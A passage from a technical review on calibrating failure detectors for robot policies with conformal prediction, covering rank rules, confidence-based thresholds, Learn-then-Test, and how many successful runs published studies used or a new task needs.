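The error was in the opposite direction on the Drawer task, where the same disagreement score with π0.5 interrupted 25 percent of successful test runs, five times the target. When the threshold is set at the highest of 20 peaks, the realized rate exceeds 25 percent in only about one in 300 calibrations. *VLA-FAIL* reports dozens of thresholds on small test sets, so a few extreme rates are expected, but this one is extreme enough that the calibration runs may not have been typical of the test runs.

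The full VLA-FAIL detector raises an alarm when either of its two scores crosses its own threshold. Each threshold has a 5 percent target, so the combined false-alarm rate can average up to 10 percent. On the Drawer task with π0.5 it reached 33 percent. The surgical robot's combined rate can also exceed the target for each camera if both cameras can stop it, because the guarantee covers each camera separately. Users who want 5 percent overall have to calibrate the combined alarm or split the 5 percent between the scores, and splitting requires more calibration runs.

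### Averages that hide the spread

The largest study of calibration size, *CheckVLA* (2026), seems at first to contradict this. Liu, Sun and colleagues monitor a simulated household robot and replan its movements when a risk score crosses a threshold. The threshold varies over time, but they calibrate it on one number per run, the highest standardized score, so the Beta law applies unchanged. From a pool of 400 successful runs, they drew 20 random subsets each of 100, 200 and 300 runs and set a new threshold from each subset. At a target of 5 percent, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.4 percent with 100 runs, 5.0 percent with 200 and 4.9 percent with 300. With all 400 runs it was 4.8 percent.

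The rank rule fixes the average false-alarm rate in advance, so the flat row of averages doesn't show that 100 runs are as good as 400. The mean of the Beta distribution is just under 5 percent at each of these sizes, and it would be exactly 5 percent with 19 runs. The averages do confirm that Liu and colleagues applied the rule correctly and that their test runs resembled their calibration runs.

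The realized rates behind these averages must have varied a good deal. By the Beta law, the realized rate of a single threshold from 100 runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and nine in ten such thresholds have rates between about 2 and 9 percent. With 400 runs, that range narrows to 3.3 to 6.9 percent. Averaging over 20 draws reduces the standard deviation at 100 runs to about half a point, which is why the averages in the row vary so little. The full pool gives one threshold for each of three separately trained versions of the system, with realized rates of 5.2, 4.5 and 4.7 percent.

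More calibration runs did improve detection, raising the share of failures caught in time to repair them from 74.1 percent with 100 runs to 77.9 percent with 400. Liu and colleagues tested no size below 100, where the false-alarm rate varies much more from draw to draw. Someone with 20 runs would learn more from the highest and lowest false-alarm rates among the 20 calibration draws than from their average, because they will have only one draw.

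## Setting a threshold that holds with a stated confidence

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta law, while the tail determines how often a bad calibration set turns up. A user who wants protection against bad sets can control the tail instead by choosing a higher rank. The calculation is exact and takes one line of code. However, a higher rank raises the threshold, so the detector catches fewer failures, and with too few runs no threshold qualifies.

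### The exact rank rule

A threshold is too low when too few calibration runs happened to land in the top share α of scores. By the formula behind the Beta law, the chance of this for the k-th lowest of n peaks is

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n−k).

The user picks the accepted risk δ and takes the smallest rank k for which this probability is at most δ. Higher ranks also satisfy the condition, but they give higher thresholds and catch fewer failures. If (1−α)ⁿ is greater than δ, even the highest peak fails the condition, and no finite threshold carries the guarantee.

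Take 22 calibration runs, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10. The ordinary rule gives rank ⌈23 × 0.90⌉ = 21, which leaves one calibration peak above the threshold. This threshold is too low if none or one of the 22 runs landed in the top 10 percent:

0.9²² + 22 × 0.1 × 0.9²¹ = 0.098 + 0.241 = 0.339.

The ordinary threshold has a realized false-alarm rate above 10 percent in 34 percent of calibration sets. The exact rule instead uses the highest of the 22 peaks, which lowers that chance to 0.9²², or 9.8 percent, just inside the accepted risk. With 21 runs, the chance would be 0.9²¹, or 10.9 percent, even at the highest peak, so the rule would return no threshold.

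The table compares the top three ranks for 22 runs. The last column gives the false-alarm rate that the user can promise with 90 percent confidence, found by solving P(Binomial(22, r) ≤ 22−k) = 0.10 for r.

| Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 10% | Rate certified at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest peak (rank 22) | 4.3% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Second highest (rank 21) | 8.7% | 34% | 16.6% |
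| Third highest (rank 20) | 13.0% | 62% | 22.4% |

If the highest peak is too cautious a threshold, a user can choose the second-highest instead. The false-alarm rate is then at most 10 percent with 66 percent confidence, or at most 16.6 percent with 90 percent confidence.

### What the higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold from the second-highest peak to the highest halves the average false-alarm rate, from 8.7 to 4.3 percent. The median rate with the highest peak is 3.1 percent, less than a third of what the user was willing to accept. But the higher threshold also makes the detector miss more failures or catch them later.

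Suppose the two highest of the 22 peaks are 0.58 and 0.71. A failed run that peaks at 0.65 would set off the alarm under the ordinary rule but not under the exact one. A failed run whose score climbs to 0.90 at a steady 0.05 per second would set off the alarm under both rules, but 2.6 seconds later under the exact one. On the real robot arm that Podolinsky and colleagues tested, missed grasps became apparent 4.7 seconds into the run on average, so a delay of that size could easily leave too little time to prevent the failure.

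The effect of using the higher rank depends on the gap between the scores of good and bad runs. It would have made little difference on the surgical robot. But if one successful run has an unusually high score, as may have happened on the Mixer task, using the higher rank can make the detector miss most of the failures it would otherwise catch.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality is too loose here

Papers on conformal prediction often use a simpler formula for the same kind of guarantee. Vovk derived it in 2012 from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, restate it: with probability at least 1−δ, a threshold from the ordinary rule has a realized false-alarm rate of at most

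α + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 22 runs and δ = 0.10, the square-root term is 0.229. The ordinary threshold at α = 0.10 is the 21st of the 22 peaks. The formula bounds its false-alarm rate at about 33 percent, while the exact calculation gives 16.6 percent. The same peak is also the ordinary threshold for α = 2/23, but using that value lowers the formula's bound only to 31.6 percent. The formula and the exact calculation both give valid bounds, but a guarantee that the detector will interrupt no more than a third of good runs is of little use.

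The formula is even less helpful for choosing a threshold. To guarantee 10 percent, the user would subtract the square-root term from that target and run the ordinary rule at the result, but 10 minus 22.9 is negative. At these settings the method needs 135 successful runs to return a finite threshold, while the exact rule needs 22.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it holds for averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, including the most variable case, a fair coin, whose variance is 0.25. Whether a good run lands in the top 10 percent is much less variable, with a variance of 0.09, and the exact rule accounts for this by using the binomial distribution itself. Even with many runs, the Hoeffding margin at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10 stays about 2.8 times as wide as the exact one. With 10,000 runs the margins are 1.1 and 0.4 percentage points, a difference few users would notice,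 but with 22 runs they are 22.9 and 6.6 points.

Someone with 30 good runs might prefer to use all of them both to build the detector and to calibrate it. Full conformal prediction allows this by refitting the model for each possible new observation, and the jackknife+ does so by refitting it with each observation left out in turn. Both have marginal guarantees, but Bian and Barber prove that neither can offer a training-conditional guarantee without further assumptions. For each method, they construct a learning algorithm that, given enough data, has an error rate of almost 100 percent on nearly a share α of the training sets and almost zero on the rest, so the average error rate is still within the limit.

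A related method, CV+, divides the data into K groups of m observations. It does have a guarantee, but the bound is 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m), which exceeds 100 percent for 50 runs in five groups of ten with α and δ both 0.10. With this few runs, a user who wants a stated confidence should keep the calibration runs separate.

### Recent small-sample corrections

Several recent papers present the exact rule in a form practitioners can use. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) calls its version the Small-Sample Beta Correction. The procedure starts from the highest calibration score and moves down the ranks as long as the chance of missing the target, computed from the Beta law, is at most δ. If even the highest score doesn't meet this condition, it returns "infeasible". It gives the same rank as the binomial sum above because the two formulas are equivalent.

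Zwart also offers a version for a limited period of use. The exact rule concerns the long-run false-alarm rate, but a user may care only about the next m runs, and the rate observed in those runs also varies by chance. To account for this, the correction uses the beta-binomial distribution instead of the Beta. For example, suppose a robot will do 20 more successful runs on a task, and the user wants no more than two false alarms. The chance of three or more false alarms is 9.9 percent if the threshold is the highest of 22 calibration peaks, and 27 percent if it is the second highest. A limited period can also require a higher-ranked score as the threshold. With 200 calibration runs and α = δ = 0.10, the ordinary rule uses the 181st lowest score, the exact rule for the long-run rate uses the 186th, and Zwart's version for the next 100 cases uses the 188th.

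Zwart tested the correction on a million simulated calibration sets of each size. With 100 calibration scores, the error rate on the next 100 cases exceeded 10 percent in 41 percent of simulations under the ordinary rule and in 9.6 percent with the correction. The figure was 0.04 percent with a bound from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that covers the whole score distribution at once. It was this low only because the adjusted target fell below zero and the simulation used the highest of the 100 scores instead.

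The more cautious methods give less informative answers. Zwart applied the three methods to predicting whether chemicals are toxic, where a cautious predictor more often answers "could be either". The average number of labels per answer, where 1 is a definite answer and 2 an uninformative one, was 1.41 with the ordinary rule, 1.54 with the correction and 1.78 with the looser bound.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues derive the same guarantee for engineering models. In their example with 100 calibration points and a target error rate of 10 percent, about 46 percent of ordinary predictors exceed the target, and about one in ten has an error rate above 14 percent. If the corrected predictor is too conservative to be useful, they suggest relaxing either the target or the confidence level.

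Their free Python code also runs the calculation in reverse, which helps in checking a threshold that someone else has set. Given the number of calibration runs and the rank, it returns an upper bound on the predictor's error rate at a chosen confidence. For the surgical robot's thresholds, each the highest of 19 peaks, the bound at 90 percent confidence is 11.4 percent, compared with a target of 5 percent.

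### Confidence in a rule and confidence in a rate

The exact rule resembles the confidence interval for a proportion. Suppose a user keeps an old threshold and sees one alarm in 22 successful runs. The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, gives an upper limit of 16.6 percent for the false-alarm rate at 90 percent confidence. The table gives the same number for the second-highest of 22 peaks, because both come from the same binomial equation. The number of alarms is random when the user tests a fixed threshold, whereas calibrating a new one fixes the number of runs above the threshold at one and makes the threshold random.

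Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that researchers have confused these two situations. They criticize three studies that certified the safety of control systems by treating the conformal guarantee as a confidence interval for the probability that the system does something unsafe. Their counterexample uses a score with two possible values and two calibration samples. The same construction works with 22 robot runs.

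A crude detector might score a run 1 if the gripper ever hesitates and 0 otherwise. If 12 percent of good runs include a hesitation and α = δ = 0.10, the exact rule sets the threshold at the highest of the 22 calibration scores. In 94 percent of calibration sets, at least one run includes a hesitation, so the threshold is 1 and the alarm never goes off because no score can exceed it. In the other 6 percent, the threshold is 0 and the detector interrupts 12 percent of good runs. The guarantee holds because only 6 percent of calibration sets lead to a false-alarm rate above 10 percent, but the rule achieves this by disabling the detector for most calibration sets. The guarantee doesn't mean that hesitations are probably rarer than 10 percent, since their rate is 12 percent whatever the calibration set.

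Clopper–Pearson gives an upper limit on the probability that a run includes a hesitation. The limit is 9.9 percent if no run includes one, 16.6 percent if one run does and 22.4 percent if two do. The conformal rule, by contrast, can at most test a single rate chosen beforehand. Coppola and Mazo recommend the classical interval for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. For a failure detector, this means using Clopper–Pearson to judge an existing threshold and the rank rule to set a new one.

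The rank also has to be chosen before anyone looks at the scores. Suppose a user sorts 22 peaks, sees that the highest is far above the others, and decides to use the second highest instead. The 16.6 percent in the table no longer applies, because the data influenced the choice of rank. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives a correction, which divides δ by the number of ranks that the data could have led to. If the user considers only the top two ranks, each gets a δ of 0.05, and the certified rate becomes 12.7 percent for the highest peak and 19.8 percent for the second highest. If the user allows any number of runs above the threshold, from zero to 22, the rate for the second-highest peak rises to about 30 percent.

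Dietrich and colleagues study sets of states that a dynamical system can reach, using 1,500 or 15,000 samples. With that many samples, the correction loosens the guarantee only slightly. At 1,500, the certified error rises from 2.3 to 2.8 percent. With a handful of robot runs, the correction loosens the guarantee considerably, and choosing the rank in advance gives a much tighter one.

For a constant threshold and independent runs, Wilks's tolerance limits give the same 9.9 percent as conformal prediction. Conformal prediction is more general, because the same rule applies to any single score computed from each run, however complicated the detector. The score can be, for example, the largest deviation from a threshold that varies over time. The marginal version also needs only exchangeable runs, whereas the classical calculation needs independent ones.

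### Bounding missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues use a procedure called Learn-then-Test to bound both false alarms and missed failures for their detector, VLA-TuG. The procedure tests each candidate threshold as a hypothesis.

The user sets a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum detection rate β. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the moment when the mistake becomes apparent, which an AI model had marked on each video. The procedure then takes 181 candidate thresholds and computes two probabilities for each:

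- the chance of seeing as few alarms among the successful runs as the threshold produced, if its true false-alarm rate were α;
- the chance of seeing as few late or missed failures as it produced, if its true rate of these were 1−β.

Both are binomial sums like those above. The larger one measures how easily luck could explain the threshold's good results, and the threshold passes if this number is small enough.

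If each of the 181 thresholds were tested at the 10 percent level, some would pass by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start at 40 of them and test upward from each, stopping at the first threshold that doesn't pass. Each sequence of tests is allowed an error probability of 0.0025, one fortieth of δ = 0.1. With probability at least 90 percent, all accepted thresholds then meet both targets. This guarantee holds whichever one is chosen, so the procedure picks the one that detected the most failures early. If no threshold passes, it abstains.

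The stricter test needs more data. With a false-alarm target of 10 percent and 90 successful runs, a threshold passes only if at most one of those runs sets off the alarm. The exact rank rule, which tests a single rank and ignores failed runs, would allow four.

Podolinsky and colleagues compared Learn-then-Test with ordinary conformal thresholds for the same detector in 14 simulated experiments, each with 66 to 90 successful rollouts for calibration. The table shows results for four of their seven false-alarm targets. Each pair of numbers gives the result for Learn-then-Test first, then for the ordinary conformal threshold.

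| False-alarm target | Experiments with a certified threshold | False-alarm rate, seen tasks | Failures detected early, seen tasks | Target met on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% / 14.2% | 39% / 65% | 86% / 14% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% / 19.2% | 58% / 73% | 71% / 21% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% / 28.6% | 68% / 83% | 86% / 0% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% / 46.1% | 85% / 92% | 40% / 0% |

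On tasks that supplied the calibration runs, the certified thresholds met their false-alarm targets in every experiment, while the ordinary thresholds did so in only 57 to 71 percent. Podolinsky and colleagues describe this as a false sense of safety, but it is roughly what to expect from a method that controls only the average false-alarm rate. By the Beta law, an ordinary threshold with a 10 percent target meets it in 63 percent of calibration sets of 75 runs and 55 percent of sets of 100, so meeting it in eight experiments out of 14, or 57 percent, is normal. The average false-alarm rates were slightly below target in all four rows.

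The certified thresholds keep the false-alarm rate within the target more often because they are much higher. At the 15 percent target, their false-alarm rate on seen tasks averaged 5.3 percent, and they detected 39 percent of failures early, compared with 65 percent for the ordinary thresholds. The true loss in early detection may be larger, because the 39 percent excludes the seven experiments in which the procedure abstained, and those probably had weaker detectors.

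The number of abstentions partly depends on which detection targets are reported. For each false-alarm target, Podolinsky and colleagues report the highest detection target that the procedure could certify in at least half of the experiments, so the procedure can't abstain in more than seven experiments at that detection target. With a false-alarm target of 15 percent, the highest such detection target was only 15 percent. With a false-alarm target of 10 percent, the procedure couldn't certify even 10 percent detection in half of the experiments.

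Neither method has a guarantee on unseen tasks, but the certified thresholds still met their targets far more often than the ordinary ones, probably because they were set more cautiously. At the 20 percent target, the certified thresholds' false-alarm rate rose from 10.4 to 15.5 percent on unseen tasks, which was still within the limit. The ordinary thresholds started at 19.2 percent, which left little room for an increase. The evidence is limited, however, because six of the 14 experiments used only two different sets of unseen tasks.

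A bound on detection also lets the user say something about how many alarms are correct. If a share π of rollouts fail, at least

πβ / (πβ + (1−π)α)

of the rollouts that set off an alarm are real failures. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.35 this gives 71 percent in the simulated experiments, where about 58 percent of attempts failed. For a policy that fails only one time in ten, the same two guarantees give 16 percent. A good policy therefore needs a much stricter limit on false alarms before its operators can trust an alarm.

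### When the average is enough

The ordinary rule can be the better choice when there are few runs. At a 10 percent target, it needs at least nine runs to return a threshold, while the exact rule at 90 percent confidence needs at least 22. With 15 runs, only the ordinary rule returns a threshold.

Someone who sets many thresholds may also care more about the total number of false alarms than about any single task. Suppose a company calibrates a detector separately on 50 tasks, with 22 runs each and a 10 percent target. Under the ordinary rule, about 17 of the 50 thresholds will have false-alarm rates above 10 percent, but the rate over all tasks will average 8.7 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. If the same few people respond to all the alarms, they will rarely see more than 10 percent of good runs interrupted. The exact rule would reduce the number of thresholds above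 the target to about five. It would also halve the overall rate to 4.3 percent, well below the 10 percent the company was willing to accept, but the detector would miss more failures on every task.

This works only if the errors are independent and the tasks are about equally busy. A camera that is out of place during all 50 calibrations biases every threshold in the same direction. If one task accounts for most of the runs, the company depends on that task's threshold almost as much as if it had only that task. And if each task belongs to a different customer, the 17 customers with too many interruptions don't benefit from the other 33 having fewer. Such a company could use the exact rule for the busiest tasks and the ordinary rule for the rest, provided it decides which rule each task gets before it looks at the scores.

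## How many successful episodes a new task or robot must supply

The minimum number of successful runs ranges from 4 to about 1,000, depending on the target rate and how sure the user wants to be of meeting it. The table gives the minimum for each combination. These numbers follow from the rank rule and the Beta law, so they assume independent runs on the new task, under the conditions in which the robot will work.

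| What the user wants | α = 0.20 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at most α on average | 4 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Rate at most α with 90% confidence, threshold at the highest peak | 11 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| Same, at the second-highest peak | 18 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| Same, at the third-highest peak | 25 | 52 | 105 | 531 |
| Rate at most α with 95% confidence, threshold at the highest peak | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
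| Same, at the second-highest peak | 22 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Same, at the third-highest peak | 30 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| Rate between α/2 and 3α/2, nine times in ten | 40 | 90 | 189 | 1,000 |

### Too few runs for any threshold

The top row gives the smallest n that produces a finite threshold. The threshold is finite only when the rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is at most n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. Huang and colleagues include this condition in their definition of the threshold by requiring α ≥ 1/(n+1), but many descriptions of the method omit it.

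If a user has ten successful runs and asks for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the rule sets the threshold at the eleventh-lowest of ten peaks. There is no eleventh peak, so the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. Testing on more successful runs will not reveal the problem, because the detector should raise no alarms on them. The user will notice only when the robot fails without an alarm.

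Other code hides the problem. Programmers often convert the rank into a quantile level, here 11/10, and pass it to a library function. The function rejects levels above 1, so they cap the level at 1. The code then returns the highest of the ten peaks as the threshold. Its false-alarm rate averages 1/11, or 9.1 percent, though it is still labeled 5 percent. The highest peak is a good threshold if the user records 9.1 percent as the target.

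The same arithmetic applies to missed failures, but the data points must be unsafe situations instead of successful runs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, tunes a warning system to miss at most a share ε of unsafe situations, using as few as 1/ε data points. The method does not guarantee a limit on false alarms, although Luo and colleagues observed few of them in a driver warning system and a robotic grasping task.

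### Paying for confidence, and for outliers

With the threshold at the highest peak, the exact rule requires (1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n must be at least ln δ / ln(1−α). Raising the confidence from 90 to 95 percent requires about 30 percent more runs, and halving the target rate α roughly doubles the number of runs.

With these minimum numbers, the threshold depends on a single run, the one with the highest peak. Using the second-highest peak instead takes 46 successes rather than 29 for the same 95 percent confidence in a 10 percent limit, and using the third-highest takes 61. At a 5 percent limit, the second-highest peak takes 93 successes and the third-highest takes 124, up from 59 for the highest.

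The extra runs make the detector more sensitive because an odd run or two no longer sets the threshold, and the false-alarm rate moves closer to what the user was willing to accept. That rate averages 3.3 percent when the threshold is the highest of 29 peaks, 4.3 percent when it is the second-highest of 46, and 4.8 percent when it is the third-highest of 61. All three carry the same guarantee of at most 10 percent, so the lower thresholds catch more failures without reducing confidence in that limit.

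Collecting 30 to 45 successes tends to make the detector less sensitive than stopping at 29. A user with 45 who wants the same guarantee still has to use the highest peak, and the highest of 45 is usually higher than the highest of 29. The average false-alarm rate is then 2.2 percent, and the user gets more confidence than they asked for. One more success would allow the second-highest peak, which would make the detector more sensitive and nearly double that rate. Someone who can't get to 46 should set the threshold from the first 29 successes, in the order in which the robot did them, and use the rest to test it. They have to choose 29 before looking at any scores.

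The bottom row of the table is for users who need a rate that is neither too high nor too low, for example to plan how many operators a site needs or to compare two detectors fairly. At α = 0.10, a user needs 90 successes for the realized rate to fall between 5 and 15 percent nine times in ten. Each number in this row leaves seven to nine calibration peaks above the threshold, which is about how many it takes to estimate a rate to within half its value. Few users will collect that many successes on a new task before deploying the robot.

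### From successes to robot runs

Only successful runs count towards these numbers, and policies often fail on new tasks. According to *SAFE*, VLAs succeed 80 to 90 percent of the time on tasks they were trained on, but typically only 30 to 60 percent on unseen ones.

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the number of runs needed to collect n successes follows a negative binomial distribution with mean n/p and standard deviation √(n(1−p))/p. The table gives the mean and the 95th percentile, the number of runs that is enough 19 times out of 20.

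| Successes wanted | 60% success: average runs | 95th percentile | 30% success: average runs | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15 | 21 | 30 | 45 |
| 22 | 37 | 45 | 73 | 96 |
| 59 | 98 | 112 | 197 | 233 |

Uncertainty about the success rate p usually affects the number of runs needed more than chance does. If a user doesn't know whether the policy succeeds 30 or 60 percent of the time, getting 22 successes could take about 73 runs or about 37. Ten initial runs give a rough estimate of p.

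In the real-robot tasks of *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), runs lasted 11 to 33 seconds (160 to 500 time steps at 15 steps per second). Putting the objects back and recording the outcome probably takes longer than the run. At a minute and a half per attempt, collecting 22 successes takes one to two hours, and collecting 59 takes two and a half to five. A task that is long and hard to reset could take several times as long.

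Successes tend to be slowest to collect in the conditions that most call for a new threshold. Römer and colleagues tested their detector in simulation under disturbances such as moved cameras and changed lighting. Their policy succeeded 79 percent of the time on the undisturbed tasks but only 34 percent of the time with moved cameras. They calibrated on 20 undisturbed successes per task, which would take about 25 attempts at the 79 percent rate. Collecting 20 successes with moved cameras would take about 59 attempts. Calibrating on undisturbed successes gives no guarantee about the disturbed runs.

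A low success rate can also leave too few successful episodes for testing. In *VLA-FAIL*, one of the two policies tried to stack a pair of T-shaped objects 104 times, many of them from unusual starting positions, and succeeded 21 percent of the time, or about 22 times. Calibration used 20 of those successes, leaving only about two to check the false-alarm rate. The detector interrupted neither, but two episodes are too few to show that the rate is low.

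At the success rates in *SAFE*, a robot will also fail about 15 to 51 times while collecting 22 successes, and the user can check the new threshold on those failures.

### Several tasks at once

A new robot usually has to do more than one task, and each task needs its own threshold unless the user has good reason to think the tasks' scores are alike. Suppose a user calibrates ten tasks separately, each with 22 successes and 90 percent confidence that the threshold meets a 10 percent limit. The chance that all ten thresholds meet the limit is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and on average one of the ten will miss it.

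To be 90 percent sure that all ten thresholds meet the limit, the user can divide the accepted 10 percent risk by ten, so that each threshold has a 1 percent chance of failing to meet it. This takes 44 successes per task. The method works even if the errors are related across tasks, because the chance that at least one threshold fails is at most the sum of their individual chances.

The number of successes needed per task rises slowly with the number of tasks, from 22 for one task to 44 for ten and 66 for a hundred, but the total rises quickly. Ten tasks with 44 successes each require 440 successes, which take about 730 to 1,470 runs at the success rates above, or 18 to 37 hours of robot time. If one task in ten may exceed the limit, 22 successes per task are usually enough, since at most one of the ten thresholds exceeds the limit in 74 percent of cases.

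Pooling the successes of all ten tasks to set one threshold seems to require far fewer successful episodes from each task, but the guarantee then covers only the false-alarm rate over the whole mix of tasks. If the tasks are equally common, a pooled rate of 10 percent could mean that the detector interrupts every successful run of one task and none of the other nine.

### Two detectors or cameras joined by "or"

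When either of two detectors can stop the robot, false alarms from both count toward the total, so the user needs more successful runs than for one detector. Both detectors can score the same runs.

If two detectors each use the highest peak score from n successful runs as their threshold, a new successful run sets off at least one alarm with probability at most 2/(n+1). Keeping the average combined false-alarm rate to 5 percent then takes 39 successes, compared with 19 for one detector. A simple way to get a guarantee with a stated confidence is to give each detector half of the false-alarm limit and half of the allowed risk of exceeding it. For a combined limit of 10 percent at 90 percent confidence, this takes 59 successes.

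A better calculation comes from John Tukey's 1947 work on tolerance limits for several measurements at once. Each of the two thresholds cuts off no more than one calibration run's worth of probability, so together they do no worse than a single threshold at the second-highest peak. By the table at the start, 38 successes are then enough for a 10 percent limit at 90 percent confidence, and 77 for a 5 percent limit. With three detectors, the comparison is with a single threshold at the third-highest peak.

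Merging the scores before calibrating needs the fewest successful episodes. The user can divide each score by its typical size, take the larger of the two at each moment, and set one threshold on the result, which again takes 22 successes. The typical sizes have to come from other data, such as the training demonstrations, because the calibration runs should set only the threshold.

A second detector may add little. On the surgical robot, the wrist camera alone caught 95.6 percent of the 320 failures. When Huang and colleagues raised the alarm if either the wrist camera or the fixed camera crossed its threshold, they caught 96.2 percent, or two more failures. The false-alarm rate stayed at 2.5 percent, but the guaranteed limit on its average rose from 5 to 10 percent.

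### What published studies have used

Most studies of failure detectors calibrate on about as many runs as the average standard requires. The table below compares their targets with what their thresholds can support. Its last two columns apply only to new runs that resemble the calibration runs.

| Study and setting | Successes per threshold | Target | Average false-alarm rate | Limit supported at 90% confidence |
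|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, each task | 19 | 5% | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| *VLA-FAIL*, each real task | 20 | 5% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| *VLA-FAIL*, simulation, pooled over a suite of tasks | 100 | 5% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Römer and colleagues, each simulated task | 20 | 10% | 14.3% | 24.5% |
| Römer and colleagues, each real task | 10 | 10% | 18.2% | 33.7% |

Huang and colleagues and *VLA-FAIL* both use enough successful episodes to meet the average standard for each score, but too few to support any threshold's own target at 90 percent confidence. A 5 percent target would have required 45 successes per task, and the robot would have needed many more attempts to get them.

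The figures for Römer and colleagues depend on how they computed the threshold. They describe it as the empirical 0.9 quantile of the peak scores, and cite split conformal prediction. The table assumes the plain quantile, which is the 18th-lowest of 20 peaks or the 9th-lowest of 10. With the rank rule from split conformal prediction, each threshold would be the next-highest peak, and the average false-alarm rates would be 9.5 and 9.1 percent, within the target.

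Their test results are fairly close to what the plain quantile would produce. The detector interrupted 19 percent of successful test runs, averaged over all settings. The quantile alone would lead to an average of about 16 percent, even if the test conditions had matched the calibration conditions. They didn't match in two of the three settings, so the disturbances probably caused some of the false alarms too. The disturbances almost certainly caused most of the false alarms from the two competing detectors that look for unfamiliar camera images, which interrupted 42 and 46 percent of successful runs.

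Römer and colleagues also repeated their real-robot evaluation with three separate draws of ten successes per task. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs left uninterrupted, varied by only about one percentage point. The thresholds may have varied more than that, because a threshold that is too low interrupts more good runs but also catches more failures, and the two changes partly cancel in the balanced accuracy. The figure is also an average over three tasks, which can hide variation on individual tasks.

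*SAFE* is harder to place in the table because it pools successes across tasks and varies its target false-alarm rate. Seven of the ten LIBERO tasks supply calibration data, with 20 rollouts each. The three policies succeeded in 54, 60 and 85 percent of attempts, so each task contributed about 11 to 17 successes. That would be enough to set a separate threshold for each task at an average false-alarm rate of 10 percent, but not 5 percent. The pooled threshold can target a rate well below 5 percent, but its guarantee covers only the mix of those seven tasks.

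Xu and colleagues set the replacement thresholds on the two-armed robot using 17 to about 20 successful episodes. Their method splits these episodes into two groups, which leaves too few for their 5 percent target.

### How many to collect

The right number depends mostly on what a false alarm costs, and to some extent on what a missed failure costs.

If a person is next to the robot and handling an alarm takes a glance and a button press, 9 successful episodes are enough to use the ordinary rule with a 10 percent target for false alarms. The actual rate could be 28 percent in an unlucky case, but the person will notice within a day and can recalibrate. If failures are dangerous or expensive, a 20 percent target is better because it lowers the threshold, so the detector catches more failures. For that target, 11 successful episodes give 90 percent confidence that the actual rate is no higher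 than 20 percent.

If an alarm takes up several minutes of someone's time, as when a remote operator has to look at the scene and restart the task, the user should collect 22 successes, and preferably 38. For a robot that completes 200 successful runs a week, with three minutes lost per false alarm, setting the threshold at the highest of 9 peaks gives about 20 false alarms a week on average. Using the highest of 22 gives about 9, which saves a little over half an hour a week. Collecting the extra 13 successes takes roughly 22 to 43 runs, a one-time use of half an hour to an hour of robot time. However, the higher threshold will miss more failures. With 38 successes and the threshold at the second-highest peak, the average is about 10 false alarms a week, and a single odd run can't disable the detector.

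Some false alarms cause harm, for example by stopping a surgical instrument halfway through a movement or spoiling a batch of material. For these, a 5 percent limit on the false-alarm rate at 95 percent confidence is reasonable. It requires 59 successes, or 93 to tolerate one outlier. A contract that promises a customer a maximum false-alarm rate calls for the same standard. If the promise covers several tasks, the user should divide the risk among them.

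An operator who runs many similar robots or tasks and cares only about the total number of interruptions can use the ordinary rule for each one, with 9 or 19 successful episodes per task.

A false-alarm target of 1 percent is rarely worth attempting on a new task. Meeting it on average takes 99 successes, or 165 to 330 runs at the usual success rates, and meeting it with 95 percent confidence takes 299 successes. It makes more sense to start with a looser target and tighten it as successful runs accumulate in normal use.

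## Collecting calibration rollouts before and during use

Twenty-two successful runs support a 10 percent limit on false alarms only if they are a fair sample of the successes the detector will later monitor. The policy, robot, cameras and task must be the same, and the starting conditions must come from the mix the robot will meet in use. The user also has to decide which runs to keep and when to stop collecting them without looking at the scores.

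### Starting conditions

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to close a three-lidded box with two simulated mobile arms. They set thresholds for a dozen failure scores from 50 successful runs with boxes of familiar sizes, then tested the policy on boxes with sizes outside the range in its training data. The policy still succeeded 41 percent of the time. Alarms based on three scores that measure how unfamiliar the scene looks interrupted 2 to 5 percent of the successful runs with familiar boxes and every successful run with the new ones.

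Agia and colleagues' score, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), did much better, interrupting 6 percent of successful runs with familiar boxes and 7 percent with new ones. It compares the spread of actions the policy proposes for the same moments in two successive chunks, and adds up the differences over the run. But a user can't know in advance that a score will be this robust, so if one run in ten will involve an odd box, about one in ten calibration attempts should start with one.

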